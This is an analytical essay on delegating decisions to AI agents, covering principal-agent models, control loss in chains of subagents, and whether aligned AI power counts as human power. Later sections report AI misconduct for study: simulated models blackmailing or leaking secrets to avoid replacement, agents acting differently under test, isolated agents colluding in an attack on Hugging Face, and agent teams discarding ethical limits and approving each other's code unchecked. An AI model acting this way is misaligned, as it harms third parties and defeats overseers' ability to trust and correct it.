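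*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes the three costs of delegation that the economists Michael Jensen and William Meckling identified in 1976. The principal pays for monitoring, the agent pays for bonding (such as guarantees of good conduct), and the residual loss is the harm the agent's decisions still cause despite both.

### When a biased agent is worth having

Suppose a finance director has to decide how much her firm should spend each month on renting computing capacity. She knows only that the right amount is equally likely to be anywhere between $0 and $100,000. An AI agent knows the right amount but always prefers to spend $20,000 more, perhaps because the company that built it also sells computing capacity.

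This example is an instance of a model by the economist Bengt Holmström, which *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States* (Anesi and Seidmann, 2009) uses as its benchmark. The right action θ is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the agent prefers θ + b, where b is its bias. The principal's loss is the square of the difference between the action and θ, so doubling the error quadruples her loss. In the example, 1 stands for $100,000 and b is 0.2.

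If the director decides alone, her best choice is the middle of the range, and her average loss is 1/12, or 0.083. If she leaves the decision to the agent, the decision is always wrong by b, so her loss is b², or 0.04. Full delegation is better for her than deciding alone as long as b is below 0.289, the square root of 1/12.

She can do better still by letting the agent choose any amount up to a ceiling of 1 − b, here $80,000. The agent reaches the ceiling whenever the right amount is above $60,000. In those months the right amount is equally likely to be anywhere from $60,000 to $100,000, so $80,000 is also what she would choose if she knew only that the agent had reached the ceiling. Her average loss in those months is b²/3, compared with b² in the others. Since those months make up a share 2b of the total, her overall loss is:

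(1 − 2b) × b² + 2b × b²/3 = b² − 4b³/3

With b at 0.2, this is 0.029. The table shows how the comparison changes with the agent's bias.

| Bias b | Principal decides alone | Full delegation | Delegation with a ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.083 | 0.010 | 0.009 |
| 0.2 | 0.083 | 0.040 | 0.029 |
| 0.3 | 0.083 | 0.090 | 0.054 |
| 0.4 | 0.083 | 0.160 | 0.075 |
| 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.250 | 0.083 |

With a ceiling, delegation is worthwhile for any bias below 0.5. At 0.5 the agent always spends exactly the ceiling, which is the amount the director would have chosen herself.

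She could also ask for the agent's advice and make the decision herself. Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues (2009) describe the classic model of this, with the same preferences as here. The agent has a reason to exaggerate, so she can't simply trust its figures. With a bias of 0.2, it can credibly tell her only whether the right amount is above or below $10,000. She then spends $55,000 if it is above and $5,000 if it is below, and her average loss is 0.061. That is better than deciding without advice but worse than handing over the decision, even with no ceiling.

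Delegation therefore reduces the director's decision control but improves her goal attainment. Her typical error (the square root of her average loss) falls from about $29,000 when she decides alone to $17,000 when she delegates with the ceiling. The agent also gets closer to what it prefers, with its average loss falling from 0.123 to 0.021, so the arrangement is positive-sum in goal attainment. Removing the ceiling would reduce their combined loss further, from 0.051 to 0.040, but the agent would get the whole gain and the director would be worse off.

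She keeps some outcome control through the ceiling, which determines the spending in 40% of months. The model doesn't cover what happens if her goals change. If she decided to save cash this year by spending $10,000 less than usual, an agent that kept choosing as before would spend too much.

The more the agent knows that the principal doesn't, the more bias she can rationally accept. Under full delegation, the most she should accept is 0.289 times the width of the range to which she can narrow the right amount. If the director could narrow it to a range half as wide, her loss from deciding alone would be only 0.021, and she would no longer give this agent full discretion. So people who lose knowledge by relying on a machine, as Bainbridge feared, also have reason to accept a more biased machine.

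But an agent that knows more isn't always better for the principal. Anesi and Seidmann prove that when the bias is neither very small nor very large, some agent that can't tell certain situations apart will serve her better than a full expert. Suppose the director lets the agent choose only between $25,000 and $75,000. An agent that knows only whether the right amount is above or below $50,000 picks the option closer to the right amount. When the right amount is below $50,000, this agent would like to spend $45,000 on average, which is closer to $25,000 than to $75,000. The director's loss is then 0.021, less than 0.029, the lowest she can achieve with the expert. If she gave the expert the same two options, it would choose $75,000 whenever the right amount was above $30,000, and her loss would be 0.041.

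The best limits can also rule out compromises. Anesi and Seidmann give the example of a jury that can't agree on a murder charge and might compromise by convicting on a lesser charge that the evidence doesn't support. To rule this out, the judge tells the jurors to convict on a charge only if they agree that the defendant committed that offence. But *Optimal delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2008) shows that, in a broad class of cases, the best limits allow an unbroken range of choices when preferences are sufficiently aligned.

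A bias may also appear only in rare situations. In the laboratory task in *Leveraging private information when interests diverge* (Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof, 2026), only the worker knows which of four situations has arisen. The worker and the manager agree about what to do in three equally likely situations and want opposite things in the fourth. If the fourth has a 10% chance and each situation calls for a different action, a manager who decides alone can be right at most 30% of the time, while the worker would be right 90%. Delegation is therefore attractive, but could still be a mistake if the wrong action in the fourth situation is disastrous.

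### Keeping the title and losing the decision

A principal can keep the right to decide and still have little influence over what happens. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. A manager with formal authority can overrule any proposal from a subordinate. But if she knows little about the alternatives, overruling a proposal may lead to a worse outcome, so it is in her interest to approve it. The subordinate then has real authority.

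In their model, the manager learns enough to choose for herself with probability E, and the subordinate does so with probability e. If she is informed, she picks her favourite project. If only he is, he proposes his own favourite and she approves it, which gives her on average a share α of the profit from her favourite. If neither is informed, nothing happens. Leaving aside the cost of becoming informed, the share of the best possible profit that she can expect is:

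E + (1 − E) × e × α

Suppose E is 0.2, e is 0.9 and α is 0.7. She makes the decision in 20% of cases, he effectively makes it in 72%, and she gets 70% of the best possible profit. If she then receives five times as many proposals and E falls to 0.04, he effectively makes the decision in 86% of cases and her share falls to 64%, even though her formal authority hasn't changed.

Aghion and Tirole find that overload, urgent decisions and sharing authority among several superiors tend to shift real authority to subordinates. That can be good for the manager, because a subordinate who expects her to overrule him has less reason to look for good projects. If she raised E to 0.5 and e fell to 0.5 as a result, her share would fall from 70% to 67%. He might also hide information that she could use to overrule him.

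The distinction helps explain why users of Claude Code approve almost every individual request but reject many more of its plans. They usually know what they want the agent to build, so they have real authority over the plan. They may know much less about whether a particular command is a good idea, and approving it can be reasonable if they lack the time to find out.

### When several people delegate to several agents

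In the delegation games of Sourbut and colleagues, people's agents interact with one another, and only the agents act. The outcome depends on each agent's own alignment and capability, and on the group's collective alignment and collective capability. Collective alignment measures how similar the agents' preferences are, and is 1 when they are identical. Collective capability measures how much of the loss from selfish behaviour the agents avoid by cooperating.

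In the example of the two self-driving cars, both take the motorway and get 3 each, although an average of 4 is possible. Their collective capability is 0 if they stay at 3 and 1 if they arrange to use different roads.

Sourbut and colleagues prove an upper limit on the principals' loss, which is the difference between the best average payoff they could have had and what they get:

loss ≤ M + r × [(w₀ − wₑ) + (1 − CC) × (w* − w₀)] + R

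M depends on how far each agent's preferences differ from its principal's, and is zero if every agent has the same preferences as its principal. The agents' highest possible average payoff is w*. If they act selfishly but make no mistakes, their lowest average payoff at any Nash equilibrium is w₀. If they make mistakes as large as their limited capability allows, the lowest is wₑ. CC is their collective capability, and r converts the agents' payoffs into the principals'. R accounts for agents that give some people too much weight.

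Suppose each passenger wants exactly what her car wants. M and R are then zero, r is 1, and the cars make no mistakes, so w₀ and wₑ are both 3. With no cooperation, the limit is (1 − 0) × (4 − 3) = 1, which equals the passengers' average loss.

R can matter even when every agent is perfectly aligned with its own principal. Suppose Ann and Ben both want a meeting room that only one of them can have. Ann would get a benefit of 10 from it, and Ben would get 4. Each agent knows its principal's preferences, but Ann's agent scores the room at 1 and Ben's scores it at 2. If the agents cooperate to maximise the total of their own scores, Ben gets the room, and the total benefit to Ann and Ben is 4 instead of 10.

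To test the limit, Sourbut and colleagues generated random games with about ten outcomes each. They varied one measure at a time, keeping the others at 0.9, with 25 games at each step. On average, the principals did better as any of the four measures rose. Alignment mattered more than capability, which Sourbut and colleagues attributed to the ease of coordinating in small games. The pattern also held in games with up to 1,000 outcomes, but the limit was less tight and so less useful for predicting actual results.

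They also tried to estimate the measures from samples of play, and found alignment much easier to estimate than capability. Judging an agent's capability requires knowing how well it could have done, which a record of what it did may not show. But their samples included the exact payoffs of the agents and the principals, which nobody has for a real AI system, so alignment may be much harder to estimate in practice.

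The principals never act, so they can get a good outcome only through their agents. The theorem is therefore about whether the principals attain their goals. A population could score perfectly on all four measures and still have no way to stop or correct an agent.

### How far the economics applies to AI agents

An employer has to give a human agent a reason to serve her, because he has goals of his own. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) argue that a similar conflict arises with AI agents, even though designers choose what to train them for, because designers can't specify everything they want. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare the reward function used in training to a contract. A complete contract would state what the agent gets for every action in every situation, but people can't foresee every situation, and writing down even those they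 can foresee may take too much work. In one case the paper cites, OpenAI rewarded an AI system for points in a boat-racing game, and the system learned to circle the targets and never finish the race.

Employers can manage with incomplete contracts because law and custom fill the gaps. If a worker is paid to carry boxes across a room and a vase appears in the way, she walks around it, even though her contract doesn't mention vases. She knows that if she broke it, she might have to pay for the damage, lose her job or feel ashamed. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes would lose no reward by breaking the vase. Today's language models are trained on a great deal of text about how people expect others to behave, and could probably infer that the owner wants the vase intact. But they may not act on that inference when a task rewards them for something else.

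Some advice on contracts applies directly to AI systems. Paying teachers by their pupils' test scores can lead them to neglect creative problem-solving, so a fixed salary may be better. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that a self-driving car may similarly need a weaker reward for speed than its designers could give it, so that it also learns to make room for other drivers.

Another remedy is to sell the business to the agent, who then bears the full consequences of every decision. For an AI system, this would mean rewarding it for everything the principal cares about. But the designers would then have to find a way to measure all of it, which is very close to the original problem.

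Pay and dismissal have no obvious equivalent for an AI agent. The miner's bonus works because he wants money, but an AI agent may not want anything its principal could pay it. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, the principal can still review the agent's actions and build limits into it. Giving the agent more freedom saves on review but raises the residual loss. For example, suppose an agent makes 1,000 purchases, 10 of which are mistakes, and a reviewer who costs $5 per purchase would catch eight of those mistakes. If each mistake costs $300, the firm loses $3,000 without review and $5,600 with it, including the reviewer's fee, so it should let the agent buy freely. If each mistake costs $1,000, the totals are $10,000 and $7,000, so the firm should pay for review.

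Rauba and colleagues think hidden information is harmless if the agent's goals match the principal's, because the agent will report truthfully. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) argues instead that conflicting goals are neither necessary nor sufficient for agency problems. An agent with the same goals can still do the wrong thing because it lacks information, and a principal who knows everything the agent knows can in theory write a contract that gets even an agent with conflicting goals to do what she wants. We think the second view fits AI agents better. An agent may know far more than its user about flights and still book one that arrives during her daughter's school play, because she didn't mention the play.

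Telling the agent more would prevent that mistake, but it could also give the agent information to use against her. *Et Tu, Brute?* (2026) uses the term "adversarial delegation" for an AI agent that recommends more expensive products to users it infers to be wealthy, although they haven't asked it to consider what they can pay. The definition depends only on how the recommendations vary, so it doesn't require the agent to have intentions. A price difference alone may be innocent, because wealthier people may want better products. The clearest case is an agent that still bases its recommendations on inferred wealth after the user has told it not to.

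Being able to copy and test AI agents gives principals an advantage they rarely have with people. The finance director could run her agent on hundreds of past months for which she now knows the right amount. If it overspent by $20,000 every time, she could subtract $20,000 from its figures in future, and her loss would fall to zero. A human buyer who found out about the correction would ask for $40,000 too much. An AI agent that didn't know about the correction, or didn't respond to it, would be easier to correct than any agent in Holmström's model. But asking ten copies of the agent for a second opinion wouldn't help, because they would all have the same bias, while the different biases of ten people might partly cancel out.

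Tests are less useful if the agent behaves differently when it suspects a test. Rauba and colleagues treat this as a familiar economic problem. Like the seller of the used car, an agent that behaves well only until it gains people's trust has hidden information, in this case about what kind of agent it is. An agent that is already working against its principal in secret is taking hidden actions. As evidence that goals can conflict, they cite Anthropic's simulations, in which models from every developer tested sometimes blackmailed people or leaked secrets when this was the only way to avoid replacement or achieve their goals. Because the simulations left the models no other way, they can show that models are capable of such behaviour, but not how often it would happen in ordinary work.

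Rauba and colleagues also argue that rational-agent models may suit AI agents better than people, because developers train AI agents to optimise an objective. This reasoning is hasty if Turner is right that a training reward doesn't specify what an AI system's goal will be. An agent with inconsistent goals, or none, can still cause agency loss, but incentives designed for a rational agent may not work on it.

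Inspection has limits too. Developers can read every number inside a model, and users can often read the reasoning it writes before it answers. But Rauba and colleagues point out that the numbers are hard to interpret and that the written reasoning doesn't always reflect how the model reached its answer. Delegating also saves the principal no time if checking the work takes longer than doing it. And a check can go out of date, because an AI agent can change after delegation, as *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) observes. A provider might update the model behind the director's agent next month, which could change the agent's bias.

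Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield note that human intervention is worse for a badly aligned agent than for a well aligned one, so an agent's willingness to ask for help could be a sign of alignment. But an agent could exploit this by asking only about choices where it already agrees with the principal. The number of questions would then be misleading, and the principal would have to look at which decisions the agent asks about.

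Limits on what the agent may do seem to carry over best of the economists' remedies, because they don't depend on what the agent wants. The finance director can set an $80,000 ceiling for an agent that no bonus would influence. She still needs some idea of its bias to choose the right ceiling, and she has to make sure the agent can't get around it, for example by passing part of the order to a subagent with its own budget.

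## What is lost along a chain of subagents

An AI purchasing agent with an $80,000 ceiling might have one subagent compare prices and another place the orders, and each might hand part of its job to further subagents. The finance director's wishes then pass through two or three agents before reaching the one that acts on them. A single delegation can go wrong because the agent is biased or knows too little about what the principal wants. In a chain, some of what the director meant can also be lost at each handoff, even if every agent shares her goals.

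### Williamson's model of control loss

The economist Oliver Williamson (1967), in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, argued that this kind of loss limits how large firms can grow. According to van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn (2015), in *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability*, he drew on experiments in which people passed a story or a picture along a line. In one, eighteen people each redrew the previous person's sketch, and an owl became a recognisable cat. Williamson thought that instructions and reports in a firm degrade in the same way as they pass between levels. Managers also have limited time, so those who supervise more people give each of them less detailed instructions.

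In his model, each subordinate carries out a fraction α of what the superior intended, and later levels don't repair what earlier ones lost. After n links, a fraction α^n of the original intention remains. If α is 0.9, about 73% remains after three links.

Each superior also directs several subordinates, so a longer chain gets far more done. If each superior directs s subordinates, there are s^n workers at the bottom, and the work done as intended is (αs)^n. The table applies this to AI agents that each direct five subagents, with α at 0.9. In the last column, each task done as intended counts as a gain of 1 and each misdirected task as a loss of 2.

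| Links | Tasks done | As intended | Not as intended | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 4.5 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 25 | 20.25 | 4.75 | 10.75 |
| 3 | 125 | 91 | 34 | 23 |
| 4 | 625 | 410 | 215 | −20 |
| 7 | 78,125 | 37,367 | 40,758 | −44,149 |

With three links, someone who could have done only a few of these tasks herself gets 91 of them done as she intended. By that count, the chain is positive-sum. But going from one link to three increases the work done as intended about 20-fold and the misdirected work 68-fold. If a misdirected task does twice as much harm as a good one does good, then with a fourth link the chain does more harm than good overall. A firm that counted only its successes would still add that link, because the number of successes would keep rising.

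Williamson's model leaves out this harm because it treats misdirected work only as wasted wages. Wages limit the firm's growth. With these numbers, another level multiplies the wage bill by 5 but useful output by only 4.5, so at some point adding a level costs more than it brings in. AI subagents may be much cheaper than employees, which would weaken this limit. Under Williamson's formula, if wages fall by half, only half as much of the original intention survives in the most profitable firm. With α at 0.9, that means six or seven more links.

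Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn added a feedback loop to the model. A boss uses earlier reports to decide what to ask, so a poor report leads to a poor question and then to a worse report. In eight of their ten simulated runs, control collapsed suddenly and never recovered. They conclude that every organisation must eventually become uncontrollable, but the collapse appeared only when they assumed that worse questions get disproportionately worse answers, not when answers worsened in proportion. The loop is still a weakness of chains, since the person who has to notice that a chain has gone wrong may be relying on reports from that chain.

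### How much of an instruction survives

Information theory has a general result about relays, called the data-processing inequality. Let X be a person's instruction, Y what the first agent passes on, and Z what a subagent passes on after seeing only Y. Then:

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

The subagent's message can't carry more information about the instruction than the message it received, however capable the subagent is.

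Suppose the finance director tells her agent whether to renew a contract. She is equally likely to say yes or no, and each link in the chain reverses the answer 5% of the time.

| Links | Chance that the answer arrives correctly | Information about her answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 0.71 bits |
| 3 | 86% | 0.43 bits |
| 5 | 80% | 0.27 bits |
| 10 | 67% | 0.09 bits |

If each link has a 5% error rate, the chance of a correct answer after n links is ½(1 + 0.9^n). Such a link is equivalent to one that passes the answer on nine times in ten and otherwise replaces it with a coin toss, so the 0.9 plays the same role as Williamson's α.

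After ten links, the outcome matches the director's decision 67% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. The firm renews the contract with a probability of 67% if she says yes and 33% if she says no, so she has lost most of her outcome control even though she keeps the formal right to decide.

A sensible subagent can repair some garbled messages. If an order for 20 office chairs arrives as an order for 20,000, the subagent can guess that something went wrong. This doesn't violate the inequality, because the subagent is using what it already knew about offices. It can use that general knowledge to make an instruction more plausible, but not to recover an unusual preference that an earlier agent dropped, such as the director's wish for chairs without armrests.

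### What slows the loss and what speeds it up

The inequality assumes that each agent sees only its predecessor's message. If the tenth agent can also read the director's own answer, with the same 5% chance of misreading it, it gets 0.71 bits instead of 0.09. AI agents can forward an instruction word for word with almost no effort, which gives them an advantage over the people in Bartlett's line. But the original may not cover the tenth agent's small task, so somebody still has to interpret it. It may also contain things a subagent shouldn't see. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) note in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a Google DeepMind proposal, that the best performance often requires sharing the full context, which reduces privacy.

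Checking the message against the original also helps. If the director corrects the message after the fifth link, the tenth agent gets 0.27 bits, as much as the last agent in a chain half as long. The economists Marris and Mueller argued in 1980 that, with effective monitoring, firms could grow without limit and lose no efficiency. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reject this because a copy can't be more faithful than the original. Their objection holds for a monitor who has only the copy, but a monitor who can consult the original can restore what the copy lost.

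The director could also inspect the results directly instead of waiting for a report to come up the chain. If she checks 10 of the 125 tasks at random, she has a 96% chance of finding at least one of the 34 that went wrong. If she finds one, she still won't know which of the others are wrong, but she will know that the chain needs attention. Firms have similar options. *Reducing Control Loss in Organizations* used Williamson's model to simulate organisations with 3 to 11 levels, and explored mentoring, stronger ties between superiors and subordinates, and a second hierarchy alongside the first.

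All of these remedies work less well if agents make the same mistakes. Suppose three subagents each misread the director's yes/no answer 5% of the time, and they vote on what she said. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong only 0.7% of the time. If all three misread the same answers, perhaps because they are copies of one model, the majority is wrong 5% of the time, as often as a single subagent.

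Shared errors also make large failures more likely. In the three-link chain, five subagents receive the director's instructions first, and each has a 10% chance of getting them wrong. If all five do, all 125 tasks go wrong. This happens in 1 case in 100,000 if the errors are independent, but in 1 case in 10 if they are identical. The average number of misdirected tasks is the same either way, so past averages wouldn't reveal the danger. Tomašev and colleagues likewise warn that too little diversity among agents could turn single failures into cascades.

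Errors can also build up in one direction if the subagents share an aim that the person doesn't have. For example, if three agents in a row each add 10% to a budget to be safe, a request for $100,000 becomes one for $133,100. Unlike random errors, these don't partly cancel out over many requests. Agents with a common aim may also approve one another's work instead of checking it, and they can start working together without any person telling them to. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were meant to be isolated had communicated with one another, and that about 700 of them took part in an attack on the AI company Hugging Face.

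### Teams of agents compared with single agents

In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a team of AI agents behaves as well as one agent running the same model. Most of the researchers work at Anthropic, and their main results are for its model Claude Opus 4.1. They wrote 12 scenarios in which a business goal conflicts with ethics.

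In ten scenarios, a simulated consultancy advises a client, and the temptation resembles conduct that a US federal agency has penalised. The agents have roles such as research director or cost analyst and email each other. AI models graded the final proposals for business value and for adherence to Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models. In the other two scenarios, a team writes software to recommend news articles or to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The researchers ran the finished programs and measured page views and misinformation for the news software, and costs and missed cases for the hospital software.

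The widest gap Shen and colleagues describe in their summary of the study is for a bank that wanted more profit from its loans. The single agent refused to target poor customers and scored 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics, on scales from 0 to 1. The team scored 0.8 for business and 0.35 for ethics. It proposed finding customers in low-income postcodes, steering them towards refinancing, and keeping records to fend off regulators.

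The next table shows how far the teams scored above or below the single agents, for Opus 4.1 and its successor, Opus 4.5.

| Setting | Business, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Business, Opus 4.5 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | +0.55 | −0.48 | +0.06 | −0.05 |
| News articles | +0.09 | −0.14 | +0.10 | −0.14 |
| Sepsis treatment | +0.16 | −0.15 | +0.01 | −0.01 |

Single agents refused more often, and a refusal gets a high ethics score, but this explains only about 22% of the gap in the consultancy scenarios with Opus 4.1. Crowdworkers who rated 74 of the proposals without knowing their source also found the teams' proposals less ethical, at 0.38 compared with 0.72. These raters were not experts in ethics, and only one person rated each proposal.

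The transcripts suggest two reasons for the gap. Agents with narrow jobs, such as financial projections, did them without considering the project's overall purpose. And when some agents objected, others ignored their emails and then stopped writing to them. In one run of the news task, one agent promised in the team's documentation to minimise misinformation, but another agent wrote code that ranked it higher. Misinformation made up 88% of the team's top 50 articles, compared with 20% for the single agent. Agents that reviewed each other's code tended to run the existing tests and approve it.

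In Williamson's model, every part of an instruction fades at the same rate. Here, the business goal survived because it was part of almost every agent's job, but the ethical limits disappeared because no agent was responsible for them. So whether control was lost depends on whose control we mean. A bank that wanted profit regardless of the harm got more of what it wanted from the team, but the agents harmed its borrowers and broke Anthropic's rules. The news client itself lost some control, since it had asked for less than 5% misinformation.

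The study is weak evidence that longer chains lose more. With Opus 4.1, software teams of two, four and eight agents all scored lower on ethics than single agents. With Opus 4.5, ethics scores fell as teams grew, but a bigger team isn't necessarily a longer chain. In the consultancy, it made little difference whether the agents were arranged in a hierarchy or a flat network.

The gap also varies with the model. Shen and colleagues found a large gap for Claude Sonnet 4 but no consistent gap for two OpenAI models. One of these, GPT-4.1, scored low on ethics even when it worked alone, so its score had little room to fall. All five models date from 2025. With Opus 4.5, the gap nearly disappeared in two of the three settings, which suggests that better training can help. In the third, the news task, Opus 4.5 made single agents and teams more ethical by the same amount, so the gap remained, and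 a developer who tested only single agents would have overestimated how ethical the teams were.

### Making chains of agents accountable

Several recent proposals would limit what agents can pass on to each other and record who is responsible. In *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026), every agent has a human owner who answers for it, and its authority to act is temporary and separate from ownership. For example, Alice could let her agent trade up to $50,000 between two set times. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) proposes checking the whole chain of permissions whenever an agent tries to act. A permission could require several people's approval, apply only under certain conditions, or limit the number of links in the chain. In the earlier example, a limit of two links would reduce the misdirected tasks from 34 to about 5, but it would also reduce the tasks done as intended from 91 to about 20.

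Tomašev and colleagues propose that each agent give its subagents only the permissions they need for their part of the task. If an agent began to behave suspiciously, the system would cancel its permissions along the whole chain. Narrower permissions are not always enough, because the system also has to track what the subagents can do in total. If an agent with an $80,000 spending limit gave five subagents limits of $60,000 each, each subagent would have less authority than the agent, but together they could spend $300,000.

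These limits restrict the damage a subagent can do, but they don't help it understand what the person wanted. Tomašev and colleagues observe that current models carry out almost any request that doesn't trigger a safety rule, so a slight misunderstanding can pass through a whole chain without any agent questioning it. They want agents to stop and ask when a request is permitted but ambiguous. In the three-link example, agents pass on 155 instructions in total (5, then 25, then 125). If they asked the director about one in ten, she would have about 16 questions to answer. That is far less work than checking 125 tasks, but it only helps if the agents ask about the right instructions.

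They also propose that agents keep dividing a task until someone can verify each piece. This could backfire, because the teams in the study by Shen and colleagues lost sight of the ethical limits by dividing the work. Every piece might pass its test while the whole breaks a rule that no test covers. Somebody would also have to test the assembled result against the original instruction.

Tomašev and colleagues suggest that if agent A delegates to B and B delegates to C, B should monitor C and send A a signed summary, because A may have no contract with C and B may not want to reveal who C is. The signature proves that B sent the report but not that the report is true, so A has to trust B's ability to check C. They would have an independent party certify B's methods. But reports can still lose information on the way up if they all pass through the middle of the chain, just as instructions do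 on the way down. Serious problems therefore need a direct route to a person, and the proposal does allow agents to refer them to a human overseer.

A clear record of who owns each agent would help a victim find someone to hold responsible, and would give owners a reason to keep their chains short and well checked. But the record wouldn't by itself give owners more control. If Alice's agent passed her instructions through ten more agents and the last one made a ruinous trade, the record would connect the trade to her, even though her instructions might have had very little effect on it.

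## Whether an aligned AI system's power counts as human power

A record that connects a ruinous trade to Alice makes her answerable for it, but it doesn't show that the trade was ever within her power. Success also leaves this unclear, since someone who earns a fortune through an AI system may have become more powerful or may only have a powerful helper. If the system's power counts as the person's, AI systems could become very powerful without people losing control.

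Whether an AI system's power counts as its user's power depends largely on how the system relates to what the user wants. In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), the AI researcher Paul Christiano called a system intent aligned if it is trying to do what people want it to do. Such a system can still make mistakes. For example, it might buy apples for a user because it thinks she likes them, when she prefers oranges. It is still intent aligned, because it was trying to do what she wanted. Learning more about her tastes would make it more useful to her without making it better aligned.

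The definition doesn't specify why the system is trying. It might have the same goals as its user, or it might serve her in exchange for something. A system that shares only her current goals may have no reason to follow her if she adopts new ones, and one that serves her in exchange for something may stop when she can no longer provide it.

### The argument for counting it

The case for treating an aligned system's power as human power has two premises and a conclusion:

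1. Whatever a person can get done through a willing agent is within her power.
2. An intent-aligned AI system is a willing agent.
3. Therefore, whatever a person can get done through an intent-aligned AI system is within her power.

The first premise fits how people usually talk about power. A general may be a poor shot, but he has more military power than any of his soldiers because they carry out his orders. The second premise seems to follow from the definition, since an agent trying to do what someone wants is willing to serve her. The system's mistakes cause agency loss, which reduces how much she can get done through it, but the rest of its power is still hers.

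If the argument is sound, an aligned system's user gains every ability the system gains. Harris's simulations seem to support this, since a human and an AI agent with identical goals always had identical POWER.

The law of agency supports the first premise. According to an old legal maxim, whoever acts through another acts himself. If a buyer authorises an agent to sign a contract, it binds her as if she had signed it. But the law generally treats someone as an agent only if he acts under the control of the person he represents, called the principal, who can usually end the arrangement when she likes. Someone who manages property for another person's benefit without having to take her orders is legally a trustee, not an agent. A principal can also be bound by a deal she had forbidden, if the other side reasonably believed that her agent had the authority to make it. Agency law therefore determines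 who has to honour a contract, and that person did not always control its terms.

The extended-mind thesis, which the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers proposed in 1998, also supports counting an aligned AI system's power as human power. They imagined Otto, a man with memory loss who writes everything he needs to know in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address in the notebook, just as other people would recall it from memory. Clark and Chalmers argued that the notebook is part of Otto's mind because he always has it with him, finds things in it easily and trusts it without checking. If they are right, then perhaps an AI system that someone consults as readily is part of that person's mind, and the system's abilities are also the person's.

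The comparison between Otto's notebook and an AI system is weak on control, which matters most here. Otto wrote the notebook himself, and nobody else edits it. An AI system produces ideas that its user never had, and its provider can alter it overnight. People who supervise automation also lose control of it by trusting it without checking. Such trust may help make a notebook part of Otto's mind, but it can't show that he controls a system that acts by itself.

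Christiano's "strategy-stealing assumption" bears more directly on power. The assumption is that if an AI system that doesn't share human goals has a strategy for gaining long-term influence, a group of people with similar resources has an equivalent one. Suppose such AI systems control 1% of the world's resources and people control the other 99%. People could divide into 99 groups, each with as many resources as those AI systems. If each group could gain influence as effectively as the AI systems do, people should end up with about 99% of the influence. With aligned AI systems of their own, people could find and carry out the same kinds of plans, and the profits would go to people.

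Christiano considers the assumption a good enough approximation to reason with, though not strictly true. He lists eleven ways it could fail. For example, an AI system that doesn't need people could threaten to release a plague, while people and the systems that serve them couldn't make the same threat as easily. Someone could also take over an aligned system's resources by manipulating the person it takes instructions from.

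The strategy-stealing argument requires people to gain flexible influence, meaning influence they can decide later how to use. One critic of the assumption imagined playing chess against a superhuman program, where a player can keep up only by letting her own program choose every move. She loses little by doing this if she only wants to win. People gathering resources for purposes they haven't yet settled could lose much more, because they would need to be able to redirect the system afterwards. The argument assumes they can do this, so it can't establish that an aligned system's power is theirs.

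### Power and luck

The political theorist Brian Barry asked in 1980 whether it is better to be powerful or lucky. In his terms, success is a person's chance of getting what she wants if she tries, and luck is her chance of getting it if she does nothing. Decisiveness is the difference between them:

success = luck + decisiveness

Suppose Ann wants the council to keep a bus route and her neighbour wants it scrapped. The council is 90% likely to keep the route if neither campaigns, and 95% likely if only Ann does. Her success is 95%, but 90 points of that are luck. If only her neighbour campaigns, the chance that the council scraps the route rises from 10% to 40%. His success is less than half of hers, but his campaign raises his chances by 30 points, six times as much as her campaign raises hers.

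Luck in Barry's sense needn't involve chance. If the council always shared Ann's tastes, she would get her way every time, and her campaigning would still change nothing. An AI system with the same goals as its user could put the user in Ann's position, raising her success to 100% while reducing her decisiveness to zero.

The first premise is therefore false if "what a person can get done" means everything that happens the way she wants, because that includes luck. The premise is plausible if the phrase means what would happen because she chose it, but a system can give her what she wants without doing so because she chose it.

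What the user knows also matters, as it did for the person with the swapped connections. An AI system might be able to design a new drug if she asked, but that does her little good if she doesn't know it can. A helpful system would tell her, and in doing so it would choose which of its many abilities to mention.

Someone who cares only about results may be content with luck, but she can't do anything if it ends. Ann can't save her bus route if the council stops wanting it, or get rid of it if she stops wanting it herself.

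### Four ways of acting for someone

Suppose Ruth has inherited a house and is equally likely to want to sell it or keep it. Four helpers could handle the matter for her.

A secretary does whatever a woman tells him. A trustee does what he thinks is best for her, which matches what she wants 90% of the time. A guardian follows the wishes she expressed last year, even in the 20% of cases where she has since changed her mind. A predictor works out what she will ask for and does it before she asks, and is right 95% of the time.

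| Helper | Decision control | Outcome control | Goal attainment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secretary | Ruth decides | Full (1 bit) | 100% |
| Trustee | The trustee decides | None | 90% |
| Guardian | Ruth decided last year | None now | 80% |
| Predictor | The predictor decides | Depends on whether she can reverse it | 95% |

With everyone but the secretary, she has less control than her results suggest. If the secretary would keep the house unless she told him to sell it, her success is half luck and half decisiveness. With the trustee, all of her success is luck.

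Ordinary records could hide a client's lack of control. Over many clients like Ruth, the trustee's decisions would carry about 0.53 bits of information about what the clients wanted, because both depend on the same facts, such as the state of the housing market. To find out whether a client has any control, we would have to see whether the trustee's decision changes when she changes her mind and the market stays the same. It would not. A company that estimated its users' control from how often its AI system's actions matched their wishes could also mistake this kind of correlation for control.

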